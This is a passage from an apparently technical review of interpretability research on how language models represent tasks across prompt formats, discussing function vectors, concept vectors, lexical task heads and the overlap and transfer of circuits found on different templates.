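| the diagonal component | (0, 1) | the answer changes |

The diagonal direction contains information about the task, and patching along it changes the answer, so it passes both tests a researcher would normally apply. But the information comes from the first number and the effect comes from the second, so the patch has connected two things that are separate when the model runs normally.

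The diagonal direction still controls the answer, which may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model. But this doesn't establish how the model usually does the task, because the patched activation (0, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, and they explore what further evidence would support a claim about a particular subspace. In the example, either patching each number separately or patching the whole activation would expose the problem.

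Task vectors avoid this problem because they replace a whole hidden state with one that occurred in a real run. Function vectors are more prone to a similar problem, because adding a vector can produce a hidden state that no prompt would. Larger multipliers increase the risk, and Da Silva and colleagues multiplied some vectors by as much as 64.

### Effects within one format

Even when an effect follows the model's normal route, its size depends on the prompts being compared. The three runs on the antonym prompt used the same arrows and line breaks, so subtracting one probability from another removes any advantage that the arrows alone give to "dirty". The subtraction does not rule out that the head works only when there are arrows, for example because it locates each label as the token after an arrow.

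Averaging activations over prompts does not separate task structure from prompt artifacts if the prompts share a template, because the average keeps the template's effect even when the words differ. The resulting vector can contain information about opposition, single-word answers after an arrow, or both, and any of these could make "dirty" more likely after "clean →".

A large indirect effect shows that a head's output matters in prompts like those tested. A different head could have an equally large effect in multiple-choice prompts, where it would have to make an answer letter more likely. That would fit Opiełka and colleagues' finding that the function vectors for the two formats are nearly perpendicular.

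## Whether the internal task signal survives a change of format

The function vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice antonyms may be nearly perpendicular because the model has no general signal for opposition, only a separate one for each format. The model may instead have a general signal in attention heads that activation patching does not identify. Opiełka and colleagues looked for such heads with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of similarity between activations.

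### Similarity by relation and by format

Take four prompts: antonyms and English–French translation, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version. Record one attention head's output at the last token of each prompt, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair. The results form a similarity matrix. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Antonyms, open | Antonyms, choice | Translation, open | Translation, choice |
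|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, open | 1 | | | |
| Antonyms, choice | 0.60 | 1 | | |
| Translation, open | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 | |
| Translation, choice | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1 |

The upper half would repeat the lower half, and each prompt is identical to itself, so only six numbers matter. The next step is to compare them with two matrices of zeros and ones. One has a 1 wherever two prompts share a relation, and the other has a 1 wherever they share a format. In the table below, the head from the matrix above is head B, and head A is another invented head:

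| Pair of prompts | Head A | Head B | Same relation | Same format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antonyms, open and choice | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| translation, open and choice | 0.12 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| open, antonyms and translation | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| choice, antonyms and translation | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| antonyms open, translation choice | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| antonyms choice, translation open | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

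A head's RSA score is the Spearman correlation between its column and one of the last two columns. Head B scores 0.83 for relation and 0 for format, and head A scores 0 for relation and 0.83 for format. (With so many ties among the zeros and ones, 0.83 is the highest possible score.)

Opiełka and colleagues did this for every attention head in Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, categories ("apple → fruit") and causes ("rain → wet"). Each relation appeared in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. They used 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that score highest for relation.

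A head could score highly without ignoring format. About a third of the same-relation pairs also share a format, and only 45% pair an open-ended prompt with a multiple-choice one, so a head could gain part of its score by telling relations apart within each format. Scoring only the pairs that cross formats would be a stricter test.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by prompt format. Those from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even when the relations differed. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, but the corresponding average was still 0.55, so they kept some information about format. Concept vectors also scored higher for relation than function vectors in all four models, but this is weak evidence because Opiełka and colleagues selected the concept-vector heads for that score.

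Opiełka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on multiple-choice prompts whose answers were words instead of letters. The function vectors for multiple choice still formed a separate group, which suggests that the difference between formats is not due solely to one calling for a word and the other for a letter.

### What a right angle leaves open

Two nearly perpendicular vectors can still contain the same signal. Suppose that a function vector has three numbers, the first for the relation and the other two for the format:

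| Prompt | Function vector |
|---|---|
| antonyms, open-ended | (1, 4, 0) |
| antonyms, multiple choice | (1, 0, 4) |
| translation, open-ended | (−1, 4, 0) |
| translation, multiple choice | (−1, 0, 4) |

The two antonym vectors have a cosine of 1/17, or 0.06, so they are nearly perpendicular. The two open-ended vectors have a cosine of 15/17, or 0.88. This is roughly the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the first coordinate of these vectors identifies the relation in both formats, and later layers could use it. Subtracting the average vector for each format would leave (1, 0, 0) for both antonym prompts, giving them a cosine of 1.

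Opiełka and colleagues argue that if concepts correspond to directions in activation space, a concept shared by two vectors should be detectable from their cosine similarity. In the example, it isn't, because format accounts for most of each vector's length. Their result establishes that format dominates function vectors, but not that the relation is represented differently in each format.

Their patching results also suggest that something carries over. In Llama 3.1 70B, they recorded head outputs in one format and patched them, one head at a time, into corrupted prompts in another. These are the largest average effects of any head on the probability of the right answer:

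| From | To | Largest effect | Function vector heads among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 | 4 |
| multiple choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 | 3 |
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 | 4 |
| multiple choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 | 4 |
| English, open-ended | multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French, open-ended | multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

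Patching head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended ones helped, but patching in the other direction hardly did. This may be because head outputs from open-ended prompts don't encode how to choose a letter, which those prompts don't require. None of the top five heads in any row was among the five main concept heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vector heads drive the answers in every format and that concept heads do not. That is reasonable for single heads, but if several concept heads carry the same information, patching one at a time could miss their combined effect.

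### How separate the two sets of heads are

In all four models, the five heads with the largest causal effects and the five with the highest scores for relation had no members in common. Two random lists of five would almost never overlap either, because these models have between 784 and 5,120 heads. Longer lists are more informative. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected overlap would be the square of the list length divided by the number of heads:

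| Model | Shared, top 5 | Shared, top 100 | Expected by chance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 13 | 2.0 |

The most important causal heads differ from the most format-invariant ones, but the longer lists of each overlap about three to seven times as much as unrelated lists would. Heads that rank high on one list are therefore more likely to rank high on the other. Both kinds of head also tend to be in similar layers.

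### Steering with the two vectors

To compare what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues added them to the ambiguous prompts that show three antonyms and then two English–French translations. One of these prompts ends with the query "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% of the probability to "sa", the beginning of "salé", and 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each format. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

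| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. The French function vector therefore still carried the relation, but also the language. In the multiple-choice prompts, each answer is a letter in brackets, and the function vector promoted the opening bracket. The bracket would be the same for any relation, so this result does not show whether the vector also carried opposition. The concept vector promoted "sweet" whichever format it came from.

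The language effect in the "salty" example also appeared in the function vectors across relations in the two larger models, but it was negligible in the smaller ones. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did, which suggests a general signal for a foreign language.

A concept vector could also favour "sweet" just because it favours English. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues presented the antonyms in Spanish and followed them with translations into English. Concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, so they were not simply pushing it towards English. In this case, the prompt apparently determined the language and the vector strengthened the relation.

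Function vectors usually had larger effects when they came from the same format as the receiving prompt. Concept vectors had smaller effects but more often kept them when the formats differed. Opiełka and colleagues also measured consistency by comparing the model's full next-token probabilities after steering with vectors from different formats, and these were more alike for concept vectors. This measure favours weak vectors, since a vector with no effect would leave the probabilities identical whichever format it came from. The change in the right answer's probability is better evidence because a useless vector would not raise it.

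Concept vectors had almost no effect in prompts without demonstrations. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains, whereas function vectors can introduce one. To explain this, Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function vector heads, which carry it out, or that they may belong to a backup mechanism that makes little difference while the main one works.

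### Demonstrations and written instructions

A prompt can also present a task with an instruction instead of demonstrations, such as "Provide a word that is the semantic opposite". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* compares function vectors from such instructions with those from demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues tested 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 50 tasks. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the instructions.

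Davidson and colleagues needed an uninformative prompt to patch into, but an instruction has no labels to shuffle. They therefore replaced the instruction with tokens sampled from the model, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They matched each replacement to the original in length and in probability under the model.

In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. But the heads found with instructions were mostly different from those found with demonstrations. The two top-20 lists shared 7 heads in each version of Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in each version of Llama 3.1 8B. Unrelated lists would share fewer than one on average, so the two sets are clearly related. In the shared heads, the outputs for demonstrations and instructions became more similar in later layers.

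Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so the improvement is not good evidence that the two vectors contain different information. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention.

They also report an asymmetry, in which the heads found with instructions are more useful for demonstrations than the other way round. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction heads had an average effect of 0.0037 on demonstration prompts, and the demonstration heads had an effect of 0.0019 on instruction prompts. However, the best heads have larger effects on demonstration prompts to begin with. As a share of what the best heads achieve on each kind of prompt, the comparison goes the other way:

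| Model | Instruction heads on demonstration prompts | Demonstration heads on instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 16% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25% | 28% |

Accuracy showed a similar asymmetry when vectors were built from one set of heads and the activations from the other kind of prompt. The better combination used activations from demonstrations. Those activations may simply be stronger, so it is unclear whether either set of heads is more general.

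Davidson and colleagues say their method did not find a common representation, but they cannot rule one out. A search for the heads with the largest individual effects could miss a common signal that many heads share.

### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found more in common between demonstrations and instructions. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied task recognition heads.) They tested 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, including antonyms, translation and capital cities. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

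Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention head's output to see which words it promotes. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, promoted words that describe the task. After "The antonym of push is", for example, one head's top words included "opposite" and "reverse". Another head gave "cities" for prompts about capitals and "companies" for prompts about who makes a product.

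The rule for selecting these heads is loose. For each task, Yang and colleagues wrote a list of descriptive words. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of its top ten words is on the list.

Random matches should be rare in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, but a head can qualify for reasons that have little to do with representing the task. It might copy a word from the instruction. On "The antonym of push is", two of the heads in the paper's examples favour variants of "ant", which looks like the first piece of "antonym". Copying can't explain a head that gives "opposite" after demonstrations alone, because the word isn't in the prompt, but demonstrations can contain other cues. The list for English–French translation has only "French" and its variants, so a head that detects French labels would qualify. Such a head might respond the same way to French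 antonyms.

Yang and colleagues collected heads separately for demonstrations and instructions, using prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, the two prompt styles shared 73% of the lexical task heads for a task. Their sensitivity analysis shows that the number of heads changes with the thresholds, but not whether the 73% overlap would hold under stricter ones. To check the word lists, they had three other language models write new ones, and the new lists identified similar heads.

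Similar tasks also share many of these heads, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the model represents a task the same way across formats. To test this, Yang and colleagues averaged each head's output over prompts in one style, multiplied the average by a chosen factor and patched it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Activations from demonstrations and from instructions had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task. Activations from a related task, such as currencies, did not have this effect on the capital-cities task, even though the patched heads were the same. This control is more convincing than the overlap because it depends on what the heads output.

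A large factor, though, can make the model produce the word that describes the task instead of doing the task. In a programming test, Yang and colleagues increased the output of the heads that decode to "Python" while the model was completing a JavaScript function. At a factor of 1, the model wrote JavaScript. At 6, in their example, it wrote Python code inside JavaScript comments, and at 10 it repeated the word "Python".

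### Weak activation as a cause of failures

In one test of Llama 3.1 8B by Yang and colleagues, accuracy on the same antonym queries was up to four times higher with some prompts than with others. They propose that different prompts activate the same heads to different degrees. In their account, lexical task heads influence a second group, retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to possible answers. For "Japan", these might include "Tokyo", and a strong signal for "city" would help select it. If the signal is too weak, the model produces something else. For example, when asked who made the Bluesmobile, it may name the film *The Blues Brothers* instead of the car's maker, Dodge.

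Several of their results fit this account. Prompts that led to right answers activated more lexical task heads, and did so more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. Adding demonstrations also increased the heads' output, and stronger output correlated with higher accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks. That correlation is weak evidence that the heads' output causes the higher accuracy, because anything else that grows with the number of demonstrations would also correlate with accuracy.

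Yang and colleagues therefore took prompts that the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the output of the lexical task heads with a scaled-up average from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. As the scaling factor increased, more retrieval heads also produced the right answer, which supports the proposed link between the two groups of heads. But all the prompts in this test started with wrong answers, so accuracy could only stay at zero or rise. Measuring the overall benefit would also require applying the change to prompts that already worked and counting how many it broke.

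A prompt can also activate the wrong task. Yang and colleagues give this example:

```
Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:
```

The intended relation is from a product to its maker, but North Korea is also the Hwasong-6 missile's country of origin. The model answered "America". Compared with prompts without the misleading demonstration, the ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for makers and activated heads for countries more strongly.

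Yang and colleagues repeated the test with lists of two numbers. When the demonstrations were "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4", the model chose the even number 94% of the time. When they were "[2, 5] → 2" and "[4, 3] → 4", it never did. The second set of demonstrations fits "choose the first number" equally well, so the model's answers were correct under a rule the prompt allowed, though Yang and colleagues treat them as a failure caused by ambiguity. The heads are also hard to interpret, because those for the even-number task decoded to words such as "pair", "two" and "couple", which could describe a list of two numbers just as well as evenness.

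Weak activation is a plausible explanation for some prompt sensitivity, especially in tasks with an obvious one-word description. Even there, it may not be the full explanation, since patching recovered as little as 10% of performance in some tasks. Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as partial and note that the logit lens would miss a task representation that does not correspond to words.

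### Why the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues found shared heads whose outputs could make the model do a task in a bare prompt. Opiełka and colleagues found heads with a more format-invariant signal, but the signal had almost no effect there. Davidson and colleagues found that the heads with the largest effects mostly change with the type of prompt. These are the main differences between the studies:

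| | Opiełka and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | open-ended, another language, multiple choice | demonstrations, instructions | demonstrations, instructions |
| How they selected heads | similar output for one relation across formats | largest effect on the answer | output decodes to words for the task |
| Heads | same set for all relations | same set for all tasks | separate set for each task |
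| Intervention | add a sum of outputs at one layer | add a sum of outputs at one layer | replace each head's output in place |

The receiving prompt is unlikely to explain the main disagreement, because Opiełka and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both tried prompts without demonstrations and got opposite results. The receiving prompt does explain why concept vectors seem useful in only one of two experiments, since they worked only when the prompt already contained the relation.

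How the researchers chose the heads probably matters more. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that distinguish all seven relations at once, and they acknowledge that this could miss a head that responds only to antonyms. They also got their best steering results with only a few heads, from one in Llama 3.1 8B to five in the largest models. Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task and changed the whole set together, which can have a large effect even if each head contributes little. Lexical task heads are also mostly different from function vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the studies describe different parts of the model.

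The choice of tasks could contribute too. Many of the 17 tasks in Yang and colleagues' study involve recalling a fact about a named thing. For "Japan:", a signal for "city" may be enough to produce "Tokyo" by association, but a signal for "opposite" requires the model to work out the opposite. Their 10% to 90% range is consistent with a large difference between these two kinds of task.

Some changes of format are larger than others. An instruction and a set of demonstrations can both end with "A:" and require the same word as the answer, whereas multiple choice requires the model to compare options and give a letter. Nadaf found no loss of accuracy when he moved function vectors between templates of different styles, such as from a natural sentence to a symbolic form. For the base version of Llama 3.1, average accuracy was 43.8% across styles and 42.4% within a style, and none of his six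 models showed a significant difference. Nadaf concludes that function vectors are independent of style. This is compatible with the near right angles that Opiełka and colleagues found, because a vector can work across many open-ended templates and still fail in multiple choice.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy, because Opiełka and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and both included antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses and plurals. One could take equal numbers of function vector heads, concept heads and lexical task heads for these relations and patch each group into the same prompts, with and without demonstrations. It would be even simpler to check whether the lexical task heads still decode to "opposite" when the antonym task is multiple choice.

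### Evidence from a closed model

All of these results come from open-weight models. Davidson and one of his three co-authors worked at Meta, which develops the Llama models, but the largest model whose activations they studied had only 8 billion parameters.

The closest study from a developer of a closed frontier model seems to be *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they describe as a lightweight production model, by looking for features, or patterns of activity that they can associate with a meaning. They report that when they asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and that these led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

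The researchers also tested whether the feature for opposition affected the answer. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the study, they replaced the values for "antonym" with values for "synonym" in the prompt "The opposite of small is", and the model answered "little" instead of "large". So in this model a signal for the relation appears to be common to several languages, and changing a signal for the relation can change the answer. This is closer to Yang and colleagues' result than to Opiełka and colleagues'.

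The prompt names the relation, so the model does not have to infer it from demonstrations. The language changes, but the kind of answer stays the same. Repeating the antonym–synonym swap on few-shot antonym prompts, both open-ended and multiple choice, would show whether the same features also control the answer when the model has to infer the relation.

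## Whether different templates use different mechanisms

A model could have one signal for opposition and still use different components to produce "dirty" in different templates. To test this, researchers compare the circuits they find for different templates. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Recent studies disagree about what a difference between two circuits means.

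### How to find a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects one component to a later one and carries the earlier component's contribution to the later one's input. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, has roughly 30,000 edges, and Llama 3.1 8B has on the order of a million.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, illustrate the method with subject–verb agreement:

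1. **Pair the prompts.** A clean prompt, such as "The book on the table", calls for a singular verb. Its corrupted version, "The books on the table", calls for a plural one.
2. **Score the edges.** Estimate how much each edge contributes to the change in the model's answer between the two prompts. Activation patching can measure this one edge at a time, but many methods use gradients to estimate all the scores together.
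3. **Prune.** Keep the edges with the largest scores, for example the top 5%.
4. **Test what remains.** Run the clean prompt again, but hold every discarded edge at its value from the corrupted prompt.

The test gives the circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces:

```
M(prompt)    = P(singular verbs) − P(plural verbs)

faithfulness = [ M_circuit(clean) − M(corrupted) ] / [ M_model(clean) − M(corrupted) ]
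```

Suppose M is −0.30 for the corrupted prompt and 0.50 for the clean one, and the circuit alone gives 0.42 on the clean prompt. The faithfulness is then 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. A value above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, and a negative value means it moves the answer in the wrong direction.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, because the denominator is then close to zero. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness was 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1 for a circuit with 31 edges, but about 80 away for a larger circuit. They recommend summing the numerators and denominators over many prompts before dividing, so that a few such sentences don't dominate the result.

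### Overlap and transfer

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. If one circuit has edges a, b, c and d, and the other has c, d, e and f, they share two of six edges, so the similarity is 0.33, even though each circuit shares half of its edges with the other. Jaccard values therefore look lower than most people would expect, but two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's edges would have a similarity of only about 0.03.

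Overlap compares the edges without running either circuit on the other's prompts. Functional transfer does run them. A researcher finds a circuit on one template, tests it on another, and compares its faithfulness with that of the circuit found there. With invented numbers for two antonym templates:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arrow prompts | Faithfulness on "Q:" and "A:" prompts |
|---|---|---|
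| arrow prompts | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| "Q:" and "A:" prompts | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The arrow circuit works almost as well on the other template as that template's own circuit does, but the reverse is not true. A single overlap figure could not show this asymmetry because overlap is the same in both directions.

### Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

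They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because nobody can test every possible template. But 15 frames produced only two groups, which suggests that a few circuits might cover many templates.

The frames also differ in more than wording. In "The book on the table", the model has to ignore the nearest noun, but in "The teachers the parent" (the start of a phrase like "the teachers the parent likes"), the verb has to agree with the nearest noun. In 6 of the 15 frames, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in their last word, so the information about that word is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the other nine, attention heads must bring it from an earlier position. If the two groups of circuits follow this division, they reflect a difference in grammar and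 not just phrasing.

Wu and colleagues give one example of transfer, between a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard similarity of 0.126, so they share 164 edges. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 18.

| Prompt | Whole model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
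|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like …" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The scores are the probability of the right kind of verb minus the probability of the wrong kind. Wu and colleagues say that the borrowed circuit pushed the "teachers" prompt in the opposite direction from the one intended. The score of −0.22 doesn't establish this, because they don't give the corrupted prompt's score for comparison. That prompt, "The teachers the parents", calls for the other kind of verb, so its score should also be negative. If it were −0.30, the borrowed circuit would have moved the answer slightly in the right direction, but if it were −0.10, the circuit would have moved it in the wrong direction.

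Transfer to the "senators" prompt went much better. The borrowed circuit recovered at least 73% of the effect, assuming the corrupted version of that prompt scores zero or less, as it should. The borrowed circuit shared less than a quarter of its edges with the prompt's own circuit, so circuits with low overlap can still transfer to a large extent.

Templates don't always separate circuits this sharply. In a model trained on code, Wu and colleagues measured an average overlap between templates of 0.37 for closing a quotation mark and 0.39 for completing an "else" or "elif" branch. Random selection would give about 0.03. They had hoped that models with mostly zero weights would merge the circuits for different templates, but found no strong evidence of this.

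### Transfer between variants of four tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer on a much larger scale. They used GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the last two with instruction tuning, and wrote 32 variants of four tasks:

- **Indirect objects.** Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary".
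- **Entity binding.** After a list of objects and the boxes that contain them, the model should name the object in a particular box.
- **Addition.** The model completes "10 + 50 =" or answers the same kind of question in words.
- **Sequence completion.** The model continues a repeated list of names.

They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested it on 200 new prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than their estimate of the noise. These are the results for the 136 pairs of variants:

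| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions in 32% of pairs. Counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded, so partial transfer was more common than complete failure.

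The median overlap was 0.45 for the seven pairs that did not transfer either way, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.54 for those that transferred both ways. Lower overlap was associated with complete failure, although seven pairs is a small sample. Overlap did not distinguish one-way from two-way transfer.

Rai and colleagues take the seven failures as their strongest evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. This seems reasonable, but we can learn little about templates from most of their pairs. Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, and nearly all of these change how many objects are on the list or which one the question asks about. In Llama, for example, eight positions give 28 pairs and seven list lengths give 21, so only 2 of the 51 pairs change the punctuation or the names of the boxes.

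A model may need extra steps for a longer list or sum without treating a new wording differently. The circuit for adding three numbers worked for two, but the circuit for adding two numbers failed on three, as expected if the longer sum needs more of the model. The other four addition pairs change only how the prompt presents the sum, and circuits transferred both ways in three of them.

Some changes of wording also change the task. In one indirect-object variant, "John gave a drink to" becomes "John was given drink by", so John receives the drink instead of giving it. Rai and colleagues nevertheless say that this preserves who gives and who receives. The answer stays "Mary" only because the rule "answer with the name that appears once" fits both versions.

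Rai and colleagues also show that finding one faithful circuit does not establish that there is one mechanism. They mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and ran circuit discovery in Llama as if the mixture were a single task:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
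| the mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. The addition circuit alone supplied 15% of its edges, the entity-binding circuit alone supplied 55%, and 28% came from both. If a researcher pooled open-ended and multiple-choice antonym prompts, a faithful circuit for the pool could likewise be two circuits joined.

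Rai and colleagues tried to separate such mixtures by grouping prompts with similar edge scores before looking for circuits. The method largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed both ways. On the remaining pairs, its circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups of prompts.

### Different edges that do the same work

Two circuits can differ because pruning kept different routes when several would have worked. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this phantom specialization, where circuits look specialised for different inputs but do the same work.

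One study used a copying task to test five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model should then produce the target. The study kept the template fixed and varied how common the words were in Pythia's training data. It used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, and ran circuit discovery on three separate samples for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

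Repeating the extraction within a band shows how much circuits vary when the kind of input stays the same. In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands, a statistically reliable but tiny difference. An overlap of 0.45 between two templates is therefore hard to interpret without repeated extractions from each template, particularly because overlap also depends on the discovery method and circuit size.

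To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one. They compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the average gain on the others:

```
transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition
```

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models. The edges that seemed specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common words.

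A test like this is informative only if it can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One opening token told the model to copy a word from the prompt, and another told it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Six models passed a separate check that the two rules depended on different components:

| | Copying in Pythia 1.4B, different word frequencies | Small transformers, two rules |
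|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 97% | −6% |

The contrast is good evidence that their method can recognise separate mechanisms when they exist, at least in a task designed to have them.

Their results were less clear-cut when they tested whole circuits instead of added edges. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on higher-frequency words, but higher-frequency circuits scored only 71.7% on lower-frequency words. They attribute the gap to the low-frequency circuits being larger and containing most of the other circuits' edges. That may be right, but it means that some of the differences between these circuits do affect accuracy.

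They also swapped the hidden state at the prediction position between prompts from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time. But the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the hidden state may already contain the answer. If it does, the swap would succeed however the model had computed the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that the model represents the answer in the same way across prompts than that it computes it in the same way.

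The closest comparison with GPT-2 small is a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, in which Makou and colleagues kept the sentence frame fixed and varied the frequency of the nouns. The circuits again differed, but transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, so changing the nouns left the mechanism much the same. Wu and colleagues changed the sentence frame and found separate groups of circuits. These findings are compatible, although the studies used different models and discovery methods. Phantom specialization could explain some of the differences between templates, but only testing the circuits on each other's prompts would show how many.

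### What would count as the same mechanism

A model can use the same mechanism for two templates without using the same components, because redundant routes can do the same work. Shared components don't guarantee a shared mechanism either. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) found that an attention head in the indirect-object task could keep its general role while carrying different internal signals in different templates. Comparing lists of heads also ignores how the heads connect. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, the accuracy of the common core rose by 0.22 to 0.85.

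Another standard is whether the circuits have the same function, meaning that each can replace the other without loss. This is a better guide to whether a finding from one template will hold in another, but it doesn't identify the rule the circuit computes. For example, a circuit based on word association could transfer perfectly between the arrow and "Q:" templates.

The third standard is that both templates respond the same way to interventions. If a signal for opposition drives the answer in both, replacing it with a signal for synonyms should change "dirty" to something like "tidy" in both. The replacement has to happen before the model has selected a word, because a later one may only copy in the answer.

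This last standard bears most directly on whether behaviour reflects a prompt artifact or task structure, because both are defined by how answers respond to change. The number of mechanisms does not settle the question. A model could use one mechanism for arrows and another for "Q:" and "A:", compute a word's opposite correctly with both, and show no artifact in its answers. It could also use a single mechanism, word association, for every template.

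Template-dependent circuits can cause measurement artifacts, since a researcher may describe the circuit for one sentence frame as the circuit for the whole task. They also make it harder to predict how the model will behave on an untested template.

### From single sentences to few-shot prompts

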